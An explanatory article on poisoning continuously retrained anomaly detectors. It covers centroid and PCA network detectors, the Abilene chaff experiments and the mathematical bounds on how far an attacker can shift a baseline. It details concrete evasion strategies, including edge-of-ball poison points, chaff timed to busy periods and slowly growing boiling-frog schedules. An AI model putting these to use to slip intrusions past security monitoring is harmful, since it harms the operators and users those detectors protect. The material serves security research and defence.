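# Poisoning of anomaly detectors that learn from live traffic

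## What is a continuously retrained anomaly detector, and how can its own traffic mislead it?

An anomaly detector learns a model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Security teams run such detectors on network traffic and user account activity. The older approach to intrusion detection relies on rules that experts write, and as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) point out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, these rules often miss new kinds of intrusion. An anomaly detector can work without a description of the intrusion because it learns from a record of normal activity, usually taken from live traffic. Normal activity changes, so the detector needs repeated retraining on fresh data. Anyone who can send traffic can therefore influence what the detector learns. Poisoning is doing this deliberately, by supplying training data that makes the model learn something useful to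 the attacker.

### Baseline, threshold and retraining

The detector's baseline is its current model of normal behaviour, which it computes from a stretch of past data called the training window. The baseline can be as simple as an average. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study a detector of this kind, which has been widely used in computer security. The detector represents each event, such as a web request, as a point x whose coordinates are measured features of the event. It computes the mean of n past points, c = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, and flags a new point if its distance from c exceeds a threshold r, so it treats anything inside the ball with centre c and radius r as normal.

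Choosing r means trading one error for another. A small ball catches more attacks but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless events that the detector flags. A large ball spares the staff and raises the false negative rate, the share of attacks it misses. In practice the number of false leads that people can chase has a good deal to do with where the line falls. NIDES, an intrusion detector that the research institute SRI International built in the early 1990s, is a well-documented case. Javitz and Valdes (1994), in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, describe how it keeps a profile of each user: which files he opens, how much processor time he takes, which terminals he logs on from. For every logged action the system computes a score

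T² = (S₁² + … + Sₙ²)/n,

where each S expresses how unusual the user's recent behaviour is on one measure, judged by his own history. An S near 0 is typical. An S of 1.96 marks behaviour so unusual that only 5% of the history matches or exceeds it. From past scores the system then works out cutoffs with known false positive rates, and a security officer might choose to hear only of alerts at a level that produces three false ones a day. The cutoff in NIDES thus comes from observed behaviour, just as the profile does.

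Retraining means recomputing the baseline on newer data, either at intervals or after every data point (online learning). NIDES retrains once a day, usually around midnight. It multiplies the old frequency tables by a decay factor and adds the day's behaviour. With the factor that Javitz and Valdes recommend, a day's contribution loses half its weight every 30 days. Kloft and Laskov's detector can update after each point by adding the new point x and dropping an old one, xₒ. The new mean is c + (x − xₒ)/n, where c is the previous mean and n is the number of points.

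Nobody checks the data the detector learns from. Javitz and Valdes required this because a system with 2,000 users has about 25 seconds per profile if it is to finish overnight, and having a statistician step in would slow the work unacceptably.

### Why the baseline cannot stay fixed

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a model was trained to describe. Most drift has innocent causes. Kloft and Laskov note that network traffic varies with the time of day, and that the calls programs make to the operating system depend on which applications are running. Javitz and Valdes attribute changes in a user's profile to changes in the user's legitimate work.

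An invented host shows what happens to a detector that ignores this. The host uploads 10 GB on an average day, and its daily totals scatter around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 GB. The operator fixes the alarm at 15 GB and never touches it again. At first 0.6% of ordinary days exceed the limit, which makes about two false alarms a year. The business grows and the average creeps up to 12 GB: now 6.7% of days exceed the limit, or 24 a year. At an average of 14 GB the share is 31%, well over a hundred days a year, and no intruder has come anywhere near the machine. The alarms multiply much faster than the uploads do, because the limit cuts into a thicker part of the curve with each step. (Had the host's uploads shrunk to 5 GB instead, the fixed limit would have stayed quiet and left an intruder 10 GB a day of unwatched room.)

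Operators therefore retrain the detector, which creates a risk that Barreno and colleagues described in 2006. An online learner by definition changes its predictions over time, so an adversary has a chance to direct the change. If he does it gradually, the attack may be hard to notice.

### Poisoning, evasion and what the attacker wants

The vocabulary for such attacks comes largely from the same group at Berkeley, which set out a taxonomy in 2006 and expanded it in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). Causative attacks, such as poisoning, influence the training data. Exploratory attacks leave training alone and exploit mistakes the model already makes. They include evasion, which means shaping an attack so that an unchanged model misses it.

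Barreno's thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), illustrates evasion and poisoning with examples from intrusion detection. An intruder who evades the detector alters the intrusion itself, for example by changing the network headers or encrypting the contents. An attacker who poisons the detector sends harmless traffic built to look like a new virus while the detector is collecting training data. Once the detector has trained on that traffic, it lets the virus through unaltered. An evader has to disguise every intrusion, whereas a poisoned baseline stays wrong until someone repairs it, and it also lets through other intruders whose traffic resembles the poisoning traffic.

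Poisoned training data need not contain anything harmful, so a search for malicious content may miss it. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues use "attack" only for what someone does to the learner and "intrusion" for what he does to the computer behind it. Their later paper gives an example from spam filtering, in which an attacker rearranges the words of a sales pitch for watches into an innocent remark. A filter that considers words one at a time cannot tell the two messages apart, so if it learns that the remark is harmless, it will let the pitch through. This works only if the filter retrains after receiving the remark and before receiving the pitch, so the attacker has to plan around the retraining schedule.

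Attacks also differ in the error they aim for. An integrity attack produces false negatives, so the detector misses the intrusion. An availability attack makes the system unusable or denies service to legitimate users. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined availability attacks as causing a large number of both false negatives and false positives. By 2010 they had narrowed the term to denial of service, usually through false positives. The narrower definition suits anomaly detectors better, since missed attacks and false alarms harm different people. One of their examples is a merchant who wants a rival's customers blocked as intruders. An attacker may also try to trigger so many alarms that the administrator switches the detector off.

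Poisoning can cause false alarms even in a detector that trains only on normal data and so has no class of known attacks to contaminate. If the attacker drags the ball that encloses normal traffic far enough in any direction, honest traffic on the opposite side falls outside it and the detector flags it. The same shift can therefore hide an intrusion on one side and raise alarms on the other, which is a problem for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Kloft and Laskov use this effect in analysing a detector that stops learning once its false positive rate climbs too high.

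Finally, an attack can be targeted, meaning it focuses on one particular intrusion or service, or indiscriminate, meaning any success will do. Barreno and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree. An attacker with a single virus to deliver has to shift the baseline until the detector accepts that virus as normal, while one who can choose among many exploits only has to shift it enough to admit the exploit closest to normal traffic.

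### What the attacker can do and know

Researchers usually assume that the attacker has what Kloft and Laskov call "append" permission but not "write" permission. He can send new data, which the detector may train on, but he cannot alter or delete the data it has stored. An outsider is in this position if he can watch traffic on its way to a server and send his own, but has no access to the server. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a paper on a different kind of learner, makes the same assumption and gives the example of honeypots, which are decoy machines that collect malware for training. An attacker cannot access the database where the malware is stored, but he can let the honeypots collect samples he has chosen.

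An attacker's inability to delete training data offers only limited protection, because a detector with a finite training window discards old data itself. If the attacker keeps sending traffic, the older clean records will eventually be gone.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows both the algorithm and the current baseline. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. The attacker could plausibly know the baseline because someone who can eavesdrop on the protected application can collect roughly the same innocent traffic and compute roughly the same mean. Barreno and colleagues (2010) make a similar choice, preferring to overestimate the attacker rather than underestimate him.

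The share of the training data that an attacker supplies depends heavily on what the profile covers. On a busy server it may be small, because it is hard to generate more traffic than the honest users do. But a profile of one user's account is built entirely from activity under that account, and whoever holds the password supplies all of it.

### Self-filtering and its weakness

The obvious precaution is self-filtering, which leaves whatever the current detector flagged out of the next training set. Barreno and colleagues examined this method in 2006, calling it bootstrapping, with a detector much like the ball above. The radius stays constant, and each retraining places the centre at the mean of the points that the detector accepted as normal.

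Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion G that lies well outside the ball. Sending G repeatedly doesn't work, because the filter discards it each time. Instead, the attacker sends points where the line from the centre to G crosses the ball's surface. The detector classes them as normal and trains on them. This moves the mean, and the ball with it, slightly towards G, so a point just beyond the old surface now counts as normal. The attacker sends the next batch there and repeats the process until G is inside the ball.

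Barreno and colleagues offer this as an illustration they can analyse exactly, not as an example of a good detector. They assume the worst case, in which every new point comes from the attacker, but the flaw does not depend on that assumption. Self-filtering compares each point with the current baseline, which the attacker is moving, so it removes crude attempts but keeps every step that stops just short of the threshold.

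The invented host from before still uploads 10 GB a day, but the operator has replaced the fixed limit with one that retrains each week to 1.5 times the previous week's average. An intruder who takes out 25 GB in one day exceeds the 15 GB limit and triggers the alarm at once. Self-filtering helps here because it excludes that day from the retraining data, so the limit stays at 15 GB. Without it, that day would raise the week's average to about 12 GB and the next week's limit to 18 GB. The intruder could instead raise uploads by 20% a week.

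| Week | Uploads per day (GB) | Alarm limit (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 25.9 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 31.1 |

By week five the host sends out 24.9 GB a day, the limit is 31 GB, and no alarm has sounded. Self-filtering has removed nothing, because it only removes flagged days and no days were flagged. The attack won't become easier to detect over time, because the rule compares this week with last week and that ratio stays at 1.2. Any steady growth below 50% a week will pass for as long as the network can carry it. A faster intruder could increase the traffic by just under 50% each week and send 25 GB a day in the third week.

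The extra uploads in the early weeks may be chaff, traffic that someone injects only to influence training, or they may equally be the theft itself. Over the five weeks they total about 275 GB above the host's normal volume, many times what a thief would have taken on the single flagged day.

Self-filtering also causes a problem when nobody is attacking. If the host takes on a new job and its traffic legitimately jumps to 25 GB a day, the detector flags each day's traffic and excludes it from training. The average therefore stays at 10 GB, and the alarm continues until a person overrides it. A smooth rise never causes this problem, whether or not it is legitimate, and the table could just as well describe a growing business. Whether a statistical test can distinguish poisoning from legitimate growth is a separate, hard question.

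Gradual poisoning happens in small steps over several updates, and the detector accepts each step as normal. It is also called the boiling-frog attack, after the inaccurate folk tale that a frog will leap out of hot water but will sit in a pot that warms slowly until it cooks. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012), which dates from a September 2009 conference, takes its title from the story and concerns systems that estimate the delay between computers on a network.

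People worried about poisoning before it had that name. In the slides of their *Next Generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES) Training Course*, Anderson, Frivold and Valdes (1994) noted that an adversary could defeat the statistical approach by "slowly moving to a new norm" or by slowly widening the range that counts as normal. They also noted that if an insider has always misused his privileges, the profile records that abuse as normal. Their possible remedies included tests for trends and fixed rules that forbid certain actions whatever the profile contains. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested poisoning against a detector built on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few directions along which data vary most.

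## How was a PCA-based network detector poisoned?

In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the detector that Rubinstein and colleagues later attacked. It was designed for backbone networks, which carry traffic over long distances between cities, and was meant to detect a sudden surge in traffic between two sites. The standard example is a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a victim with more traffic than it can handle. Such a flood is hard to see on a single backbone link because the link carries traffic for many pairs of sites, and the normal variation in that traffic hides it. The detector therefore analyzes all the links together.

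### The detector step by step

Rubinstein and colleagues used records from Abilene, a research backbone that connected American universities. In 2004 it had 12 sites and 15 two-way links between them. Counting each direction separately and adding one link into and one link out of every site gives 54 links to measure. Each link was read every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week, so a week of traffic fills a matrix Y with 2,016 rows and 54 columns. The row y(t) holds the traffic volume on every link at time t.

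The operator cares about flows, but Y contains measurements of links. A flow is all the traffic that enters the network at one site and leaves it at another, and 12 sites make 144 flows. The routing matrix A relates flows to links. Its entry for a link and a flow is 1 if the flow passes over that link and 0 if it doesn't. If x(t) lists the flow volumes, then y(t) = A x(t). With 144 unknown flows and only 54 measured links, the operator can't calculate the flows exactly. But a flood of volume δ on flow f is still recognisable, because it adds δ to each link on the flow's route and nothing to the others. This adds δA_f to y(t), where A_f is the column of A for flow f.

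After subtracting each link's average, PCA then finds the direction v₁ in the 54-dimensional space along which the rows of Y vary most, then the direction v₂ of greatest remaining variation at right angles to v₁, and so on. Lakhina and his co-authors found that four of these directions, called principal components, capture most of the variance on Abilene. So few are enough because many links get busy and quiet at the same hours. The space that the four directions span is the normal subspace, which the detector uses as its baseline.

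Every new reading, again with the averages subtracted, then splits into two parts. If V is the matrix with the four components as its columns, the normal part is VVᵀy(t). What remains is the residual,

y_a(t) = (I − VVᵀ) y(t),

the part of the reading that the model of normal behaviour does not explain. The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of the residual, ‖y_a(t)‖², exceeds a cutoff called the Q-statistic. The operator chooses a tolerable rate of false alarms, and the formula for the Q-statistic turns it into a cutoff on the assumption that the residuals follow a bell curve.

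A busy Monday morning raises traffic on most links in roughly the usual proportions, so the increase stays within the normal subspace and leaves a small residual. A flood raises traffic only on the links along one route, which breaks those proportions and puts most of the increase in the residual.

Rubinstein and colleagues assume that operators retrain the detector weekly with self-filtering, so each week's principal components come from the previous week's unflagged readings. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that the method assumes the remaining training data are free of malicious traffic.

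### Trouble without an attacker

The detector needs careful handling even on unpoisoned data. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, ran Lakhina's own code on a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a backbone that connects the research networks of 30 European countries. They measured how widely the addresses and port numbers in the traffic were spread, rather than traffic volume. This spread changes when, for instance, a crowd of users visits one web server. They inspected a large share of the alarms by hand to decide which were false.

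The results depended heavily on how many principal components the detector kept. On Geant, with traffic grouped by the router where it entered, the false positive rate ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% with between two and six components. With traffic grouped by incoming link, going from six components to eight raised the rate from 9.2% to 31.6%. The best number differed between networks and between ways of grouping the traffic, so an operator could not rely on a setting that had worked elsewhere.

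They also found no reliable method for choosing the number of components to keep. One rule from the earlier work keeps components until it reaches one on which the traffic shows a spike of more than three standard deviations. On Geant's entry routers, this rule keeps two components, which gives about three times as many false positives as the best choice. On Abilene's entry routers, it keeps none. Another method plots the variance that each component captures and uses the bend in the curve to choose the number. It usually comes within one or two of the right number, but even an error that small is enough to do damage.

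Ringberg and colleagues found that a large enough anomaly can become one of PCA's leading components, because PCA cannot distinguish variance caused by daily routine from variance caused by an accident. The detector then treats the anomaly as part of normal traffic. In Geant's records for November 2005, they found a short but drastic event that the detector largely missed because the event had contaminated the detector's baseline.

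They could not say how often this happens or how many anomalies the detector misses in general, because they judged only the events it had flagged. Finding the rest would have meant searching an enormous record for unlabelled anomalies. According to Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May later traced some of the instability to the detector's failure to account for how readings relate over time. They proposed a different decomposition, but Nelson notes that its resistance to poisoning still needed study.

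### How chaff turns the subspace

The Geant event contaminated the baseline by accident, and it was large enough for an operator to see. An attacker wants the same effect from less noticeable traffic. PCA ranks directions only by how much the data vary along them, so he can send chaff of varying volume along the flow he plans to flood later. The extra variance pulls the principal components towards that flow.

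In an invented example, a network has two links, A and B. Traffic on A has a standard deviation of 10 units, traffic on B has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated. The detector keeps one principal component, which lies along A because A varies more, so any variation on B is residual. The detector raises an alarm when the residual reaches three standard deviations, which is 6 units, so a flood of 12 units on B sets it off.

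The attacker now sends chaff on B throughout the training week, with a standard deviation of 11. The chaff is unrelated to B's normal traffic, so their variances add. B's variance rises from 4 to 4 + 121 = 125, exceeding A's variance of 100. The leading component now lies along B, so a flood of 12 units there leaves no residual.

Less chaff can also work, by raising the detector's cutoff. Chaff with a standard deviation of 4 brings B's variance to 20, and the component stays on A. But the detector computes its cutoff from the poisoned week, so three standard deviations of the residual are now 13.4 units, and the flood of 12 passes.

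In this example the component jumps from one link to the other, because the links are unrelated. On a real backbone they rise and fall together to some extent, and the components turn by degrees. Let s² be the fraction of the squared length of A_f that lies inside the normal subspace. Leaving aside ordinary noise, a flood of volume δ produces a squared residual of

δ² ‖A_f‖² (1 − s²),

and the largest flood that stays under a cutoff Q has volume √Q / (‖A_f‖ √(1 − s²)). If poisoning raises s² from 0.1 to 0.9, the attacker can send three times as much traffic without an alarm, even if the cutoff has not moved.

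### Three attackers with different knowledge

Rubinstein and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to send a flood of traffic across an internet provider's backbone to a victim on the other side. He controls customers' machines at the site where the flood enters, or has broken into a router there. He can add traffic but cannot delay or remove anyone else's. They also assume he does not falsify the traffic reports that routers send to the detector, because conflicting reports from neighbouring sites might expose the compromised router. They compare three such attackers, who differ mainly in what they know about the traffic.

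The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the network's traffic. Every five minutes he decides at random whether to send chaff (junk traffic), and if he does, he always sends the same amount.

The locally informed attacker can see the current volume on the link where he injects traffic. Many networks export such figures, which he might intercept, and from a compromised router he could read them himself. He sends chaff only when the link is already busy, in the amount

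c(t) = (max{0, y_S(t) − α})^θ,

where y_S(t) is the volume on his link, α is usually its average, and θ sets the strength of the attack. Rubinstein and colleagues call this scheme Add-More-If-Bigger.

Timing matters because variance depends on squared distances from the average. Suppose the attacker has 2 units of chaff to spend. If he sends them when the link is exactly at its average, the squared distance goes from 0 to 4. If he sends them when the link is already 5 units above average, it goes from 25 to 49, a gain of 24 for the same amount of traffic. (The chaff also shifts the average a little, which the example ignores.)

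The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can inject chaff anywhere. Nobody is likely to have such powers, and Rubinstein and colleagues include him to find out how far this kind of poisoning can go. His task is an optimisation problem. He chooses a matrix of chaff C, limited in total volume, so that a detector trained on Y + C will miss the largest possible flood on his chosen flow. The exact problem resists a direct solution, so they replace it with a simpler one,

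maximise ‖(Ȳ + C) A_f‖ with total chaff at most θ,

where Ȳ is the traffic with the averages subtracted. In other words, he makes the traffic along the target's route vary as much as possible.

The solution puts all the chaff on the links of the target flow. If it is right, a more indirect plan, such as poisoning a huge flow that already dominates the components and then flooding a smaller one that shares some of its links, would do no better. The locally informed attacker would then lose little by being confined to one entry point, and his disadvantage would come from what he cannot see. However, the derivation assumes that all the components carry equal variance, which Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge is untrue of real traffic.

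### What one week of chaff achieved

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the schemes on records collected from the Abilene network between March and September 2004. The attacker poisoned the traffic in week 20, the detector trained on that week, and the floods came in week 21. They picked these two weeks because the unpoisoned detector missed the fewest attacks in them. The baseline error rate therefore shows the detector at its best and can't be taken as typical of the network.

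Rubinstein and colleagues simulated floods by editing Abilene's traffic records, replacing the volume of one flow in one five-minute slot with a value that earlier work treated as clearly anomalous. They did this for each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 slots, for a total of about 290,000 test floods. All the floods had the same volume, whether the flow was normally large or small. Because the residual grows with the size of the flood, a different volume would change the percentages. They accepted this limitation to compare detectors and levels of poisoning on equal terms.

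*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reported the first results. On clean data the detector missed 4% of the floods. When the locally informed attacker added an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along his route, the miss rate doubled. When he added 10%, it reached 24%. The uninformed attacker gained less from the same amount of chaff.

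The longer paper of 2009 gives slightly different figures for the same kind of attack. The detector misses 3.67% of floods on clean data and 28% after the locally informed attacker has added 10% more traffic. Rubinstein's doctoral thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, summarises the result as a sevenfold increase for 10% more traffic. The summary gives no rates, but 28% is seven times 4%, so he most likely used the later measurement with a rounded baseline. With the unrounded 3.67%, the multiple is 7.6, which the 2009 paper describes as nearly eight. The baseline is practically the same throughout. The difference between sixfold and sevenfold comes from the poisoned rate, which was 24% in the first publication and 28% in the second.

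The globally informed attacker did better, raising the false negative rate to 38% with 10% more traffic and above 90% with about 30% more. Rubinstein and colleagues thought someone would probably notice the poisoning at that higher volume. They judged the local scheme the better trade-off and used it for most of their other experiments.

With a 28% chance of evasion, the detector still catches nearly three floods in four. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that the figure is an average over single five-minute windows, so an attacker who fails can try again. But each failure raises an alarm, and an hour-long flood has to evade detection in twelve windows in a row. The figure is also an average over 144 flows, which are not equally well guarded. Nelson reports that in the unpoisoned detector the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently left small residuals. This made them easy routes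 for evasion even without poisoning, and an attacker who could choose his route would look for flows like these.

Chaff raised the detector's cutoff, but lowering it again did not restore the old performance. Rubinstein and colleagues varied the cutoff over its whole range and recorded how many floods the detector caught at each false positive rate. With 10% chaff, the detector was clearly worse at every useful setting, and with 20%, its average performance was close to random guessing. By then, the poisoned baseline had lost most of the information that separated floods from ordinary traffic.

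At the detector's usual cutoff, both false alarms and detections fell as the chaff increased. Poisoning the centroid detector can expose the attacker by causing extra false alarms, but here the operator would see fewer alarms and might well take that as an improvement.

Rubinstein and colleagues reported in 2008 that adding principal components to the detector's model of normal traffic did not usefully protect it either. This fits the geometry, because each additional component enlarges the normal subspace and shrinks the residual subspace.

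### Several weeks of slowly growing chaff

An attacker can also spread the poisoning over several retrainings. In this boiling-frog attack, the attacker uses the local scheme but starts with a small θ and raises it each week. Each new detector trains from scratch on the readings that the previous one did not flag, then screens the next week's more heavily poisoned traffic.

The researchers tried four schedules, in which traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The second column of the table shows the traffic after three weeks, calculated by compounding these rates. The other results come from the 2009 paper and Nelson's thesis.

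| Weekly growth | Traffic after three weeks, relative to the start | Floods missed | Chaff discarded by self-filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +3% | Rises over many weeks | About 5% each week |
| 2% | +6% | Rises over many weeks | About 5% each week |
| 5% | +16% | 50% after three weeks | About 5% each week |
| 15% | +52% | Over 70% after three weeks | High at first, about 5% after a month |

Self-filtering did little to stop any of the poisoning schedules. On the three slower schedules, about 95% of the chaff entered the training data each week. On the fastest schedule, the detector rejected a larger share at first, when it was still almost clean and the amounts of chaff were large. After about a month, enough chaff had entered the training data to change the baseline. From then on, the detector rejected no larger a share than on the slower schedules, even though the doses kept growing.

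Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that growth of 2% to 5% a week can poison the detector while going unnoticed. Each discarded reading was also an alarm, so whether people would notice depends on how many alarms they are used to. The attacker sends chaff only when his link is busier than average. If that is half the time, and the 5% is a share of readings, the detector flags about 50 of his five-minute slots a week. Those alarms would be hard to notice on a network with many false alarms, but on a network with few, 50 alarms that all involve the same route should prompt someone to investigate.

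It is also unclear whether a slower attack requires less chaff overall. *Antidote* reports that the slow attack matches the others with far less chaff, and *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) likewise describes a large reduction in chaff for a moderate increase in duration. To reach a 50% false negative rate in a single week, the attacker had to add about 18% to the traffic on his route. In the slow attack, if growth of 5% a week compounds, the links carry 5%, then 10%, then 16% more traffic than at the start. The third week's increase is nearly as large as that of the one-week attack, and the chaff over three weeks adds up to about 31% of a normal week's traffic, against 18%. The slow attack does clearly allow smaller steps, since no week differs from the one before it by more than 5%. The comparison is rough because the one-week and multi-week results come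 from different data.

### Why the long test used simulated traffic

Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of Abilene's real records but did not use them for the multi-week attack, because traffic changed so much over that time that PCA did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without poisoning. They could not tell whether other networks behaved the same way or whether this dataset was peculiar.

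The researchers instead generated artificial traffic modelled on week 20. For each flow, they fitted a set of regular waves with periods from an hour and a half to seven days, then added random noise for ordinary variation and occasional larger bursts for natural anomalies. The noise differs from week to week, but the underlying pattern stays the same. The data include no growth, new customers or rerouted traffic, so the attacker causes the only lasting change.

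Rubinstein and colleagues admit that such steady traffic is unrealistic, but argue that this strengthens their result, because PCA ought to succeed on steady traffic and the attack defeated it anyway. The argument is sound as a demonstration that weekly retraining with self-filtering is unsafe. On the slower schedules, the filter let through nearly all of the attacker's chaff, even though nothing else disturbed the traffic.

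The figure of 50% after three weeks was measured on a model network, and the experiment produced no comparable figure for Abilene itself. On a real network, the components shift each week as traffic changes, which could help or hinder the attacker. Natural changes might swamp a small dose of chaff or undo the previous week's progress, in which case he would need more than three weeks or more than 5%. They might also hide the attack. In the simulation, a chart of weekly volume on the attacked links would show a steady climb with no innocent cause in the data, but on a growing network the same climb could pass for new business.

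Any such figure would also need a different starting point. A detector that works poorly from week to week misses attacks before anyone poisons it, so poisoning might add fewer missed floods than in the simulation while the total number missed was higher. The one-week results avoid this problem because they use real traffic, but they cover only the pair of weeks in which PCA worked best. Rubinstein and colleagues ran the same attacks against ANTIDOTE, the more robust detector they designed as a replacement, so these limits also apply to the tests of the defence.

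## How far can an attacker move a detector that keeps learning?

The percentages from the Abilene experiments depend on one network's traffic and on the size of the test floods. For the centroid detector, which treats points within a certain distance of its training data's mean as normal, the amount of attack data needed to shift it can be derived from the update rule. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces this question to the design of systems to catch viruses and intrusions. Nelson and Joseph calculated the amount in 2006 for a detector that keeps all its data. Kloft and Laskov then extended the analysis to detectors that discard old data and to attackers who supply only part of the traffic.

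### Where the poison goes

The detector starts with a centre c₀, the mean of n clean points. It uses self-filtering and updates the centre after every point it accepts, but its radius r never changes. Kloft and Laskov think this reasonable because staff usually set the threshold by hand after looking at false alarms, and they note that a radius the detector learned for itself would give the attacker a second thing to poison. (The PCA detector had this weakness, since chaff raised its cutoff.)

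The attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion A that lies outside the ball. Let a be an arrow of length one pointing from c₀ towards A. The displacement after i updates is

D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r,

the distance the centre has moved towards the intrusion, measured in radii. Sideways movement doesn't count. An intrusion three radii from the original centre requires D = 2, because the detector accepts it once the centre is within one radius.

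Suppose the attacker sends a point at an offset b from the current centre, and the new point has weight 1/n in the mean. The centre then moves by b/n, and D grows by (b · a)/(nr). The detector discards any point whose offset is longer than r, so b · a is largest when b has length r and points straight at the intrusion. This confirms that the edge of the ball is the best place for the poison, and each point there adds 1/n to the displacement. Taking the largest step every time is also the best plan over the whole attack, because a step's gain doesn't depend on where earlier steps left the centre.

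### A detector that forgets nothing

If the detector keeps every point, the mean rests on more data after each update. The first poison point gains 1/(n + 1), the next 1/(n + 2), and so on, so

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The logarithm is the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i, which is slightly larger than the sum. Solving for i gives the number of poison points the attacker needs:

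i ≥ n(e^D − 1).

With n = 1,000, the attacker needs at least 6,389 points for an intrusion three radii out and at least 19,085 for one four radii out. The number of points grows exponentially with distance because the attacker's early points stay in the mean, and the later ones have to outweigh them.

The formula also applies to legitimate traffic. If a company's normal activity moves two radii away, the detector will be just as slow to follow. Kloft and Laskov therefore see little practical use in making the number of requests an attacker needs grow exponentially, because a detector that keeps all its past data loses the ability to adapt, which was the reason for retraining it. Exponential growth also doesn't guarantee a long attack. At one request a second, 6,389 requests take less than two hours.

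### A detector with a fixed window

A detector that keeps only n points has to remove one whenever it accepts another. The simplest rule to analyse is average-out, which removes a point's worth of the current mean, so that the new centre is c + (x − c)/n. Old data fade gradually under this rule, much as they do in NIDES. The weight of a new point stays at 1/n for ever, each poison point gains the same amount, and

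D = i/n.

The intrusion three radii out now costs 2,000 points. Removing a randomly chosen point gives the same result on average.

A plain sliding window, which drops the oldest point, is easier to poison than average-out because it removes the clean data first. Average-out removes a little of everything, including the attacker's earlier points. Under the same recurrence with n = 1,000, the attacker reaches D = 2 against a sliding window after about 1,160 points, and over long distances he moves the centre twice as fast as under average-out. Kloft and Laskov treat the two rules as similar, which is correct in that the displacement grows steadily under both, but this hides the difference in speed.

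They also tested nearest-out, a rule that looks safer because it removes the stored point most like the new one, which should preserve the variety of the training data. The attacker's best strategy is to find a stored point with a lot of empty space around it and place his own point as far towards the intrusion as he can while the stored point is still its nearest neighbour. The detector then replaces the stored point with his. In a simulation with 100 training points and 500 poison points, the displacement still grew linearly. With two features per point, the attack was about as slow as against a detector that never discards points. With many features, it was faster than under average-out.

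This happens because even nearest neighbours are far apart in high-dimensional data. If the stored points divide the ball into n equal cells, each cell's radius is roughly n^(−1/d) times the ball's, where d is the number of features. For n = 100, this is a tenth of the ball's radius in two dimensions and about 95% of it in a hundred. Replacing the nearest neighbour in high dimensions therefore moves the mean almost as much as replacing any other point would.

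### An attacker who supplies only part of the data

So far we have assumed that every new point comes from the attacker, which is realistic for a stolen user account but not for a busy web server. Kloft and Laskov next assume that each new point comes from the attacker with probability v and from honest users otherwise, and that the honest points are centred on c₀. They use the average-out rule.

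When the centre has moved by D, an attacker's point still pushes it forward by 1/n. An honest point now pulls it back, on average by D/n, because honest traffic has stayed where it was. Per update, the expected push is v/n and the expected pull is (1 − v)D/n. The pull grows with the displacement and the push doesn't, so the centre slows down and settles where they balance, at

D = v/(1 − v).

The full expression for the expected displacement after i points, with honest ones now included in the count, is

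E(Dᵢ) = [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i] · v/(1 − v),

which climbs towards that ceiling and never passes it. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii. With n = 1,000 he gets 61% of the way there within the first 1,000 points, and after that patience gains him very little. A longer window slows his approach but leaves the ceiling where it is. To reach an intrusion at displacement D he needs a share of at least D/(1 + D), or D poison points for every honest one.

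| Intrusion's distance from the centre (n = 1,000) | Least poison needed, nothing forgotten | Poison needed, average-out | Share of traffic needed when honest data also arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 radii | 1,718 points | 1,000 points | 1/2 |
| 3 radii | 6,389 points | 2,000 points | 2/3 |
| 4 radii | 19,085 points | 3,000 points | 3/4 |

If the attacker sends exactly two thirds of the traffic, the centre moves slowly towards D = 2 but never reaches it. If the attacker sends 70%, the expected displacement reaches 2 after about 6,500 points, of which about 4,500 are the attacker's.

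The ceiling applies to the average displacement, but the centre also moves at random around that average. For n = 1,000 and v = 5%, the corresponding bound on the variance permits a standard deviation of about 0.024 radii, almost half the ceiling. An attacker whose target lies just out of reach can therefore keep trying until the centre happens to drift towards it. A larger window reduces this random movement. When Kloft and Laskov simulated an attacker with 5% of the data and a window of 100,000 points, the displacement, averaged over ten runs, closely followed the predicted curve.

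### Capping false positives

The calculation of the ceiling assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, however far the centre has moved. This can't be true in the example with D = 2, because the original centre is then outside the ball. Suppose all honest points lie very close to c₀. The detector starts rejecting them once D passes 1, which an attacker can achieve with slightly more than half the traffic. Self-filtering then discards the honest data, so nothing pulls the centre back and only the attacker's points train the detector. The attacker would therefore need only slightly more than half the traffic to reach D = 2, rather than the two thirds given in the table.

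He can't do this quietly, since every rejected honest point is a false alarm. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap. When the detector rejects more than a fraction α of honest points, it assumes that it is under attack and restores a safe state, with the centre back at c₀. The expected displacement then stays below

[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)].

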